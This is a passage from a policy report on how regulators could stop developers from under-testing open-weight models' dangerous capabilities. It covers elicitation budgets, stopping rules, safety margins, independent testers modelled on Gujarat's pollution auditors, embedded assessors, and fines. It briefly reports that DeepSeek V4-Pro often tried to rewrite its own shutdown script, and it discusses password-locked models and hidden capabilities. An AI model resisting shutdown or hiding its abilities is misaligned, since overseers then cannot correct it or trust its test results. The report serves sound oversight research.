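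A regulator could instead require budgets large enough that no run fails because it ran out. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) used such budgets to compare 19 open-weight and seven closed models on a cybersecurity benchmark. The two best open-weight models matched or beat the two strongest closed ones. An inspector can easily check whether the budget cut a run short. But the rule would not help if a model gives up early, as gpt-oss often did on hacking tasks.

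A rule can tie the testing budget to the threat by naming an attacker for developers to imitate, but this works only if the description includes numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one company 75% for linking its elicitation effort to attackers' resources, but called for details of those resources and of how much computing the company would use for fine-tuning. A regulator could borrow the more precise description in the Code's glossary, which the Code uses in its rules on protecting weights from theft. It describes a group comparable to ten experienced security professionals, with several months and up to €1 million for one operation. That sum is in the same range as the seven-figure computing budget that OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss. If the regulator chooses the attacker, the developer can't pick an incompetent one.

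The remaining option is to keep testing until the score levels off. This addresses the problem that a score is only a lower bound, and AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets" that use the same idea. On a set of healthcare questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. The method is harder to apply to hacking. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that progress through simulated attacks rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing budget. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau.

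When scores rise this way, a developer can make the curve look flat by taking small steps. Suppose a score rises by 4 points each time the budget doubles. The gain from multiplying the budget by k is

4 × log₂(k).

A 10% increase adds about half a point, which looks like a plateau, but a tenfold increase adds 13 points. A stopping rule must therefore specify the size of the increase. It also needs an upper limit, because testing would never end if the score kept rising. The named attacker's budget can provide that limit.

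### METR's guidelines and later protocols

METR (2024) made an early attempt to specify when a tester has done enough. The tester works on one set of tasks, the development set, and saves another for the final test. The tester begins with basic fine-tuning and good tools, then looks at why the model still fails.

METR's guidelines sort the failures into three types, each with its own treatment:

| Type of failure | Example | What the team does |
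|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Fix it wherever it appears, including in the final test, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea | Try to fix it on the development set, then accept what remains |
| Trade-off | The model checks its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on the development set and accept what remains |

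The team can stop once it has dealt with every spurious failure and either all the other major causes of failure or the five most important. An outsider can check this by reading the transcripts, because the team has to explain each failed run. If the score falls after the team excludes or repeats some runs, METR treats that as evidence of gaming.

At the end, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to find one. The declaration matters because it commits the developer's staff to a claim that others could later show to be false.

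METR called its recommendations informed guesses and had not yet used the whole method in an evaluation. Sorting failures also takes judgement. A tester who wanted a low score could label a fixable failure as real, make one poor attempt to fix it, and move on.

Government testers have since added more structure. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, AISI asks researchers to establish a baseline, run a pilot study, fix glaring failures and report both the techniques that worked and those that didn't. The institute describes elicitation as "part science, part craft", which suggests that it can't be reduced to a checklist.

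The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes the US, the UK, the EU and Japan, suggests in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that testers split their tasks three ways. They explore with two to five tasks, tune their methods on 70 to 80%, and save the remaining 20 to 30%, unseen, for a final test. They also record every setting they tried and discarded. The document is for outside evaluators, but a developer could follow the same steps.

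### A worked specification for an open model

One rule can combine these pieces. Suppose a policy sets its release threshold at 60% on a hacking test, and the regulator has chosen the €1 million attacker from the Code's glossary. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Part of the test | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Version | The final weights that the developer plans to publish, further trained not to refuse |
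| Training data | Public accounts of software exploits, solved practice tasks, and any hacking material that the developer removed from the original training data |
| Training methods | At least three, with the best result going forward |
| Staff and time | Six people, including two with professional hacking experience, for at least 20 working days |
| Tasks | 400 in total: 4 for exploration, 96 for tuning and 300 for the final test |
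| Attempts | Ten per task, with a task counting as solved if any attempt succeeds |
| Stopping rule | Stop when a tenfold increase in tokens and another round of training each solve no more than two extra tuning tasks, or when spending reaches the attacker's budget |
| Record | Every run and setting, including discarded ones, with staff hours, computing costs and a reason for each final failure |

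The developer also records a digital fingerprint of the weights it tested, so that anyone can check after release that the published file is the same one. Requiring the developer to retrain the model on material removed from its training data closes a gap in OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, which did not retrain the model on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. Trying several training methods guards against the problem that Rosati and colleagues found, in which a model that resists one form of retraining can be changed quickly by another.

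The final test has more tasks than the International Network's starting point would give it. A 20 to 30% share of 400 tasks is only 80 to 120, few enough that luck could decide the result. The International Network notes that the absolute number of tuning tasks matters more than the percentage.

Suppose a developer follows the rule. Its model solves 34 of the 96 tuning tasks with refusals removed, good tools and 10 million tokens per attempt. Training on hacking data raises that to 42, and 100 million tokens per attempt raises it to 47. The team then tries a billion tokens, which adds one task, and another round of training, which adds none, so it can stop. On the final test, with 100 million tokens per attempt, the model solves 147 of 300 tasks, or 49%.

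Those 3,000 final runs would cost only about $3,600 at DeepSeek V4-Pro's advertised price of about $1.19 per run with this token limit. At the price of Claude Opus 4.5, they would cost about $255,000. For a cheap open-weight model, most of the expense would be the 120 days of staff time and the retraining.

### Fixing the plan before the score is known

A developer that writes its plan after seeing the results can choose whichever tasks, settings and scoring method put the model under the threshold. Preregistration prevents this by recording the plan first. The International Network calls it best practice for evaluators to document, review and approve their experiments before they start working with the model.

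*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, turns the idea into a step-by-step protocol. Two of the authors work at the EU's AI Office. Testers register their goals and plan, then explain any later changes. The authors are mainly concerned about companies that make their models look good by reporting only favourable comparisons. A developer trying to stay below a release threshold wants a low score instead, but the same record would show if it ran three tests and published only one.

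Elicitation is hard to plan completely, since a tester often learns what a model needs only by watching it fail. A strict plan could also help a developer that wanted a low score, by giving it an excuse not to fix a broken tool. The rule should set the threshold, the final tasks, the scoring and the minimum effort, but leave testers free to do more. Testers would only have to explain a change that might raise the score, but would need the regulator's approval for one that might lower it.

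This makes higher scores more likely, which could be unfair if the developer kept the luckiest of many final runs. In the worked specification, the developer has the extra freedom only on the tuning tasks and runs the 300 final tasks once, apart from repairs to obvious faults.

A developer could preregister a weak test and carry it out as planned, so a regulator would have to check the plan against the required effort before testing began.

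### Safety margins and the burden of proof

The Code requires a safety margin that accounts for under-elicitation, later improvements in capability and the chance that safeguards will fail. It doesn't specify how large the margin should be, so we can't tell from the Code whether the 11-point margin in the worked example is enough.

A margin can be calculated from its parts. Chance alone justifies an allowance of

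1.64 × √(0.49 × 0.51 ÷ 300) ≈ 4.7 percentage points,

if the regulator accepts a 5% risk of error from this source. Suppose the regulator adds 8 points for better methods that attackers may discover after release. The developer must then treat its 49% as 61.7%, and the model is over the threshold. To stay under, it could have solved at most 141 of the 300 tasks.

The 8 points are a guess. METR has outlined research that could provide better evidence for setting such allowances, and a regulator could also use the gains people have made on earlier open-weight models after release.

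Because a fixed margin favours careless testers, the regulator could set a larger margin for later improvement, say 25 points, for any developer that skipped fine-tuning. If the developer in the example had stopped before any training on hacking data and scored 35%, that would count as about 65% and fail. A truly weak model that scored 20% would count as about 49% and pass, without its developer paying for the full test. A developer with a borderline model would have a reason to test harder, since it could get the smaller margin only by doing so.

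Thin evidence helps the developer if a regulator must show that a model is dangerous before restricting it, but it counts against a developer that must show its model is below the threshold. In the example, using 30 final tasks instead of 300 raises the allowance for chance from 4.7 points to 15.

The Code leans towards the second arrangement. It lets signatories use less than state-of-the-art methods only if those methods can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk (Samwald and colleagues). *Declare and Justify* proposes that developers state and defend the assumptions behind their tests, including that they have considered all the important threats, that the test tasks are good proxies for real ones, and that elicitation was adequate. It concludes that many of these assumptions can't currently be justified well.

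A duty to rule out danger, taken literally, could block almost every capable open-weight model, because no test proves an upper bound on capability. A more workable rule would require proof against a stated level of attacker effort. In the example, the developer would have to show that the €1 million attacker could not reach 60%, with the allowances included. That claim covers only one kind of attacker over a limited period, and the developer should say so.

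### A minimum tier inferred from general scores

A regulator could also use the scores that developers want to be high. A very low hacking score already looks suspicious beside a high programming score, and a minimum tier would turn that suspicion into a rule, much as the output floor limits how far a bank's own figures can reduce its capital:

score used = the larger of (measured score) and (predicted score − allowance).

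Suppose that among thoroughly tested models, the hacking score is usually about 0.9 times the programming score, minus 5 points. A developer reports 90% on programming and 35% on hacking. The predicted hacking score is 76%, and with an allowance of 10 points the regulator would treat the model as scoring 66%, which is over the 60% threshold. For a model with 70% on programming, the minimum would be 48%, too low to affect the decision on its own.

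The size of the allowance determines how many honest developers the presumption catches. If prediction errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 6 points, about one honest model in twenty will score more than 10 points below its prediction. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro shows how an honest model can fall short, since the company removed hacking material but kept general programming tasks. Developers should therefore be able to overturn the presumption by running the full specification. Banks can't overturn the output floor in a similar way, but they also can't prove that their loans are safe through a month of more thorough testing.

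Building the prediction may take relatively little testing. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) used results from thousands of models to estimate the upper range of open-weight models' scores on general tests. By choosing carefully which models to test, it got nearly the same estimates with about 20% of the full testing budget, and with as little as 5% on two of the tests. It did not predict dangerous abilities, for which far fewer models have thorough scores. If a regulator fitted its prediction to weakly tested models, their low scores would lower the minimum for everyone else.

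Developers would have trouble avoiding the minimum by hiding their programming scores, because customers want those scores and the regulator could run public programming tests itself at modest cost. A developer could deliberately make its model worse at programming, but it would lose sales.

### Where such a rule could fail

Money and time don't guarantee skill. Six people could spend 20 days on the worked specification and achieve less than one good researcher would in two days. The Code calls for relevant qualifications, such as a doctorate or three years' experience, but those are weak evidence that a team can get the most out of a particular model. A more direct check is to give the team a model with a hidden ability and see whether the team can recover that ability. METR suggests testing the procedure on models of this kind, known as password-locked models. This would expose an incompetent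 team, but a competent one could still do well on the exercise and then hold back on its employer's model.

Specific requirements also go out of date. When AISI raised its token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million, the estimated length of hacking task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from about two hours to 14 hours. A law that fixed the lower limit would now require a misleading test. A "state of the art" standard avoids this problem but leaves developers unsure how much testing is enough. A sensible compromise is to put the general duty in the law and the numbers in an annex that the regulator revises, perhaps every six months. The version in force when testing starts would apply throughout.

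The testing will burden small developers most, since they may struggle to spare six skilled people for 20 days. Under the Code, smaller companies can submit less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help, but Appendix 3.2 doesn't lower the standard of elicitation for them. The International Network leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test can count as good practice. The sliding margin would help, because a small developer with a weak model could accept the 25-point allowance and skip most of the work. A small developer with a strong model would still have to do the work, but this is harder to object to because the danger doesn't depend on the company's size.

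Thorough testing also produces a copy of the model with its refusals removed and months of training in hacking, which is what the rule is meant to keep from attackers. That copy would be worth stealing, particularly if the test results led the developer to withhold the original. Tse and colleagues point out that once a malicious version exists, others can pass it on. The developer should train the copy on isolated machines, restrict access to a few people, and delete it when the regulator no longer needs it. Keeping the training recipe equally secure would let someone recreate the copy if there were a dispute. If the developer does release the original, stealing the copy would save attackers from having to retrain the model themselves, but it would not give them anything they couldn't eventually make.

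The hardest problem is that anyone can keep working on a model once its weights are published. Falling prices alone could make a test result out of date. If the cost of tokens falls tenfold, the same €1 million buys ten times as many attempts or much longer ones. Where scores rise by 4 points with each doubling, that would add 13 points, more than the 8-point allowance in the example. The regulator could cover this by requiring a test at the prices it expects in two years, but that would not cover a training method that nobody has invented yet. A developer that met every requirement could therefore still publish a model that someone later made dangerous. The main evidence that the developer had tried properly would be the record of its runs, settings and spending.

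## Do outside testers get more truthful results?

Outside testers are more likely to be truthful when the company they check does not choose or pay them. The best evidence is an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where new rules on who chose, paid and checked the auditors cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. In AI, developers still choose most of their outside testers and often have some control over what those testers publish.

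### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat that are likely to pollute heavily have had to send the state regulator a yearly audit. Each factory hires an audit firm, whose staff visit three times a year to measure the pollution in the factory's smoke and waste water. The regulator can cut off electricity to a factory that breaks the limits and withdraw the licence of an auditor who files false reports.

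These safeguards did little to restrain auditors who needed the factories' business. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant would cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

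To check the auditors' figures, the researchers had engineers from independent colleges repeat the measurements without warning. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors had reported 93% of factories as within the limit, with 73% between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The engineers found only 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. They seem to have invented many figures that would pass without looking suspiciously low.

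The researchers and the regulator randomly picked about half of 473 factories to follow new rules for two years. Each had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. The engineers repeated a random fifth of the readings, typically about ten days later. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

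| Result | Factory chose and paid the auditor | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Soot and dust readings that auditors put just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings that engineers found just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Some audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time. These firms reported more pollution at the factories they audited under the new rules, so the improvement can't be due only to better auditors joining the experiment.

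The factories responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, although a few extremely dirty plants in that group account for part of the difference. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. The regulator usually threatened closure or cut off power only when a factory was far over the limit, so a factory slightly over it had little to fear from an honest report.

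Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began earning bonuses for accuracy, which suggests that the bonuses helped. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could take the higher fee and still write a false report in return for a bribe. Without random assignment, an auditor known for leniency would still attract business.

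### Adapting the Gujarat rules to AI

A regulator could assign each borderline AI model to a testing group and pay the group from a fund that all developers support. Because there are so few models, random checks would need to be much more frequent than in Gujarat, where an audit team could cover up to 15 factories a year. If each factory had a one-in-five chance of a repeat visit, a team covering 15 factories would have a 96% chance of facing at least one. At the same rate, a developer with three borderline models would have only a 49% chance, so rechecking every model near the threshold would make more sense.

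Accuracy pay would also need a different design. The engineers' readings were a good guide to the true level of pollution, so it made sense to reward auditors for matching them. But two AI testers can agree on a low score because both made a poor attempt. It would be better to pay testers a bonus for getting a higher score from the model than the developer did, with transcripts to prove it. Testers would have a reason to look for high scores but could not easily exaggerate them, since anyone with the transcripts could check whether the model had solved the tasks.

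### METR's review of the gpt-oss tests

OpenAI asked METR and other reviewers to examine its retraining method before releasing gpt-oss. METR saw an early draft of the research paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a retrained version of o4-mini, a different OpenAI model. It made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI would consider only those that improved elicitation or added tests, concerned catastrophic risk, and could be done within 14 business days.

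OpenAI's o3 had already beaten expert scores on three of the four biology tests in use at the time. The exception was ProtocolQA, the error-finding test, so a model's result there could decide whether OpenAI rated it High. In its review, METR asked for extra checks on that test and for training on more material like it. OpenAI fixed errors that had made scores too high, reran every model, and added practice protocols with planted mistakes to the training. The fixes would lower a model's score and the extra training could raise it, so the reviewers were correcting both overestimates and underestimates of ability.

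OpenAI reported adopting nine of the 17 recommendations. METR lists eight as implemented in its table and describes another as partially addressed in the text. OpenAI adopted five of the seven recommendations on elicitation but only two of the six for further tests.

METR considered one recommendation, to set out clear criteria for a High rating, only partially addressed. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. Outsiders could therefore judge how OpenAI got its scores, but couldn't tell what score would have stopped the release.

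METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its statement. METR says this process did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft and published versions of the paper, saying drafts were confidential. METR had used those differences to discuss how OpenAI responded to the request for clear criteria, so the agreement kept some relevant evidence from readers.

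### Concordia AI's evaluation of DeepSeek

Concordia AI's evaluation of V4-Pro-0813, the final version of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, is closer to the old system in Gujarat, because DeepSeek hired its own tester. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro* dates the preview to 24 April 2026 and the final version to 13 August. NVIDIA lists the same August date for the final version's release on Hugging Face, where developers publish weights. Concordia AI published its evaluation in November, about three months after the model became publicly available to download.

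The evaluation shows that a tester chosen by the developer can still report unfavorable results, in this case that the model had often tried to rewrite its own shutdown script. But this finding was about the model's tendencies, and a release threshold usually depends on the most a model can do. It is also unclear whether DeepSeek could have edited or delayed the report.

Concordia AI has other ties to the industry, including the risk framework it wrote with Z.AI, one of DeepSeek's competitors. A tester can learn how developers work through such ties. But it could also lose future projects if it writes a harsh report, which is the pressure that corrupted the auditors in Gujarat.

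### How METR corrected an Anthropic risk report

METR's recent work on Anthropic shows how outsiders can correct a developer that measures itself against a threshold, although the work did not involve open weights. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for how much AI speeds up the company's progress in AI. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

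In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had considerably sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was a speed-up of just under two times and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

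METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it might soon meet its threshold for accelerated progress. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met that threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, so it did not simply accept METR's view of the mid-July models.

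Someone who read only the public report could not have made this correction. The report's wording was close to the truth, but it presented an uncertain estimate near the threshold as a statement that the company was below it. A developer could do the same with a capability score of 59% when the threshold is 60%.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because publishing it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers cannot check most of the reasons for those conclusions.

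METR had also criticised the previous report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it objected that Anthropic's February argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it fully. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response. Repeated reviews can let outsiders see whether a company corrects its mistakes.

A company's right to edit or block an outside review matters even when the company doesn't use it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But if a company vetoes a critical review, the public may never learn that the review existed.

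### Assessors inside the companies

An embedded assessor works at an AI developer for weeks or months and can see records that outsiders normally can't, including the unreported runs, budgets and messages that could show why a capability score was low.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six of them have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity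 group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in December, to examine how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce, a nonprofit research group, is unpaid, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

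Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, and Transluce will disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused. A rule for capability tests could usefully require the same disclosure of refused requests, because a developer's refusal to share discarded runs would be informative.

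Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people spent four months at OpenAI. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This could be a serious obstacle to exposing deliberate under-elicitation, since the best evidence might be a tester's account of a manager's instructions. Apollo can at least say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

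Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but argues that they fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. He also thinks Goodfire's role closely resembles contract work. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and OpenAI had reportedly considered buying the company. An assessor in that position may do excellent technical work but is a poor choice to judge whether its client tested honestly.

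OpenAI's first embedded projects concern alignment and monitoring during training and internal use. None checks whether an open-weight model is really below a release threshold. Assessors could use the same access to check this, but Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded work may achieve little if assessors lack resources or their findings have little influence on decisions. An assessor who finds a weak test would need some way to delay the release.

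### Tests by governments

Government institutes are the most independent of the testers described here. They choose which models to test, use public money and can publish without the developer's approval. They also don't need permission to test a model once its weights are public.

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that its overall capabilities were about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek released the preview on 24 April, so the tests probably came after the weights were public. An overall average is also a poor guide to whether a model crosses a release threshold for one dangerous skill.

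Outside testers can run weak tests too. The UK's AISI, for example, compared open-weight models without any special effort to elicit their full capabilities. To check a developer's claim about the worst an attacker could do with a model, an institute would itself have to retrain the model.

None of these AI cases combines all the features of the new rules in Gujarat.

| Case | Who chose and paid | Access | Developer's control over publication | Timing |
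|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on gpt-oss | OpenAI chose; METR mentions no fee | Draft paper, data description and transcripts from another model | Had to approve METR's statement | Before release |
| Concordia AI on V4-Pro-0813 | DeepSeek commissioned the work | The model with and without guardrails | Unclear | Published about three months after the weights |
| METR on Anthropic's August report | Anthropic gave METR the access; payment unclear | Private report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information | After the public report |
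| METR inside Anthropic | Anthropic chose; its criteria rule out financial dependence | Similar to an employee's | Can redact some findings but has no veto | Continuing |
| Transluce inside OpenAI | OpenAI agreed to the project; no fee | Selected models, tests and records | Can request redactions; no results on internal-only models | From December 2026 |
| CAISI on V4 Pro | The US government chose and paid | Open weights | None | Probably after release |

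### The EU's duty to use outside evaluators

Under Appendix 3.5 of the safety chapter in the EU's Code of Practice, companies that sign the code must have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and good information security, and they must agree to protect commercial secrets. The companies must give them adequate access, information and time.

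There are two exemptions. The first is the "similarly safe or safer" provision, and a weak benchmark result can help a signatory qualify for it. The second applies if a signatory searches early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but cannot find any. The signatory must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

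The second exemption is sensible when there are few good testers, but a reluctant company could exploit it by offering three days of access under strict confidentiality terms, then reporting that nobody suitable had applied. The AI Office would need to examine the terms of the offer as well as the length of the search.

Appendix 3.5 also lets the signatory choose the evaluator. It doesn't require outside evaluators to be paid from a central fund or assigned at random, or their work to be routinely repeated. The qualification requirements should keep out incompetent testers, but Gujarat's auditors also had to be qualified, and that didn't prevent misreporting.

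### Which checks catch a weak test?

An outsider can review the developer's method, rerun its test or make a fresh attempt to bring out the model's abilities. In the earlier example, a model scored 55% with good tools and 64% after retraining and extra attempts, against a threshold of 60%. Suppose its developer had stopped at 55%.

A method reviewer could see that the developer had done no retraining and ask for some. Such a review is quick, doesn't require handing over the weights, and works best before testing is finished, which is when METR did its review of gpt-oss. But the reviewer depends on the developer's description of the method, which might look fine even if the developer had retrained the model badly.

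A rerun with the same tools and settings would give about 55% again, confirming that the developer had reported its weak test accurately. Reruns help catch invented or lucky scores. A rerun with many new questions would usually expose a developer that had published only the lowest score from several small tests.

In a fresh attempt, outsiders use their own prompts, tools and training. This is the most direct way to expose under-elicitation, because they could find the 64% that the developer missed. The road tests caught Volkswagen for the same reason, whereas its cars would have passed another run of the official laboratory test. OpenAI has used open-ended testing for some closed models, and says that outside teams applied their own methods to GPT-5 in areas including hacking and planning laboratory work. FAR.AI's work on Inkling is an example for an open-weight model.

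The formula from Bova and colleagues shows why a different method helps. If the developer's total test sensitivity is R₁ and the outsider's is R₂, and their tests fail independently, the chance that both miss a dangerous ability is

exp(−(R₁ + R₂)).

In the earlier example, a developer that secretly halved its effort had a sensitivity of 0.675 and missed 51% of dangerous models. If outsiders then ran an independent test with the same sensitivity, the share missed by both would fall to 26%. If they repeated the developer's method exactly, they would miss mostly the same models, and the figure would stay close to 51%.

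An outside test that finds no new capabilities is weaker evidence than one that does, because outside testers can also fail to elicit a model's full capabilities. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* reports that METR had less time to test o3 than earlier OpenAI models, and that METR expected more elicitation to produce higher scores. If a developer can cite a rushed outside test as confirmation of its own results, the public may be worse informed than if there had been no outside test.

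Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders should start testing well before the final version exists, partly because a model can be dangerous inside the company during development. For an open release, someone still has to test the final weights, since attackers will get those. But outsiders who have worked with earlier versions could have their tools and training data ready.

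### Skill, security, cost and timing

Few groups can do this work well. METR alone accounts for several of the cases here, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms worked across the two groups of factories, so a regulator could assign them at random and drop the bad ones. Random assignment would achieve little in AI testing if only two or three groups can retrain a large model.

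The shortage also makes testers dependent on developers in ways that a ban on fees wouldn't fix. A nonprofit that takes no money from developers still needs access to their models, and a developer that dislikes its conclusions can invite another tester next time. A regulator could remove that threat by assigning the tester and requiring the developer to cooperate.

Giving outside testers a copy of unreleased weights for a fresh attempt creates a security risk, because a thief could publish the copy. Testing groups are already targets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March, then probed its systems in May and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information in either case. Outsiders can reduce the risk by working on the developer's machines, but the developer may then be able to watch what they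 try and control which tools they install.

Governments can pay for outside testing more easily than nonprofits can. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the Gujarat reforms cost an extra $1,300 per factory and produced $7,300 in benefits. No comparable estimate exists for AI. The specification in the previous section would take 120 days of skilled work, and a full new attempt by outsiders could take another 120 days, plus computing. Transluce can do a six-week project without charging a fee, but unpaid nonprofits could not do this for every borderline model.

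Timing is the hardest problem for open-weight models. A test after release can correct the public record, warn defenders and make regulators more sceptical of the developer's next report, but the developer can't recall the weights. A rule could require the developer to give an assigned tester the final weights at least 20 working days before releasing them. A developer that already plans a staged release, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, could have this test done while the model is available only through its own servers.

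## Can penalties and the shape of the rule make an honest result pay?

A large enough fine can make a strong test worth running if the developer thinks someone will find out about a weak one. In the invented payoff example, the maximum fines in California and New York are far too small, though the EU's could be enough to deter a large company. Regulators can also change the rule so that a low score brings less reward.

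### How large the fine must be

In the example, choosing the strong test costs the developer $14 million on average. A developer that chooses the weak test pays a fine only if its model is over the threshold, which has a 30% chance, and someone then discovers it. If q is the chance of discovery and F is the fine, the strong test is the cheaper choice when

0.3 × q × F ≥ $14 million.

If the chance of discovery is 10%, the fine must be about $467 million. At 50%, about $93 million is enough.

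Better detection is often more useful in practice than a larger fine, although doubling either the chance of discovery or the fine has the same effect in the formula. A company with $300 million cannot pay a $467 million fine, and threatening it with more than it owns adds no deterrence. It could pay the $93 million fine that would be enough with better detection. Companies also give less weight to distant penalties. If the fine arrives five years later and the developer discounts future penalties by 10% a year, the fine must rise from $467 million to about $750 million to have the same effect. Penalties this large are rare but possible, as Volkswagen's US cases cost it about $20 billion.

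### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from these models, according to AGORA's archived copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Both bans exempt honest statements that the developer had reasonable grounds to make.

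Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the fines, which apply only to the larger developers. A California Legislature analysis of the bill lists several changes that softened it, including the good-faith exception and a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

SB 53 mostly doesn't penalize a weak test that the developer describes honestly. A developer that truthfully reports testing the released version, with five attempts per task and no retraining, has probably complied if its framework allows such a test. A developer could be fined if its framework promised a helpful-only test, or if it announced a score below the threshold and hid a run that scored above it. This gives developers a reason to promise little in their frameworks.

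The law also covers hacking less fully than biological weapons. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a biological weapon, but includes cyberattacks only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk might therefore not cover a false statement about how much a model helps a human hacker.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. The governor signed the original version in December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same ban on misleading statements, with the same exception. It also requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they assess thresholds, which could make a vague framework harder to defend, but it sets no standard for the test itself. The amendments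 cut the maximum fines by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

These laws have little enforcement history. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

SB 53 leaves other laws in place, so a developer that misleads people in California could pay more than the SB 53 cap. In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI. California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) describes the state's accusation that the company misled and endangered the public by developing and testing models without adequate safeguards. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also alleges deceptive safety claims.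 Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations. The case is about hacking by AI agents, not a weak test before an open release.

### The EU and a possible federal law

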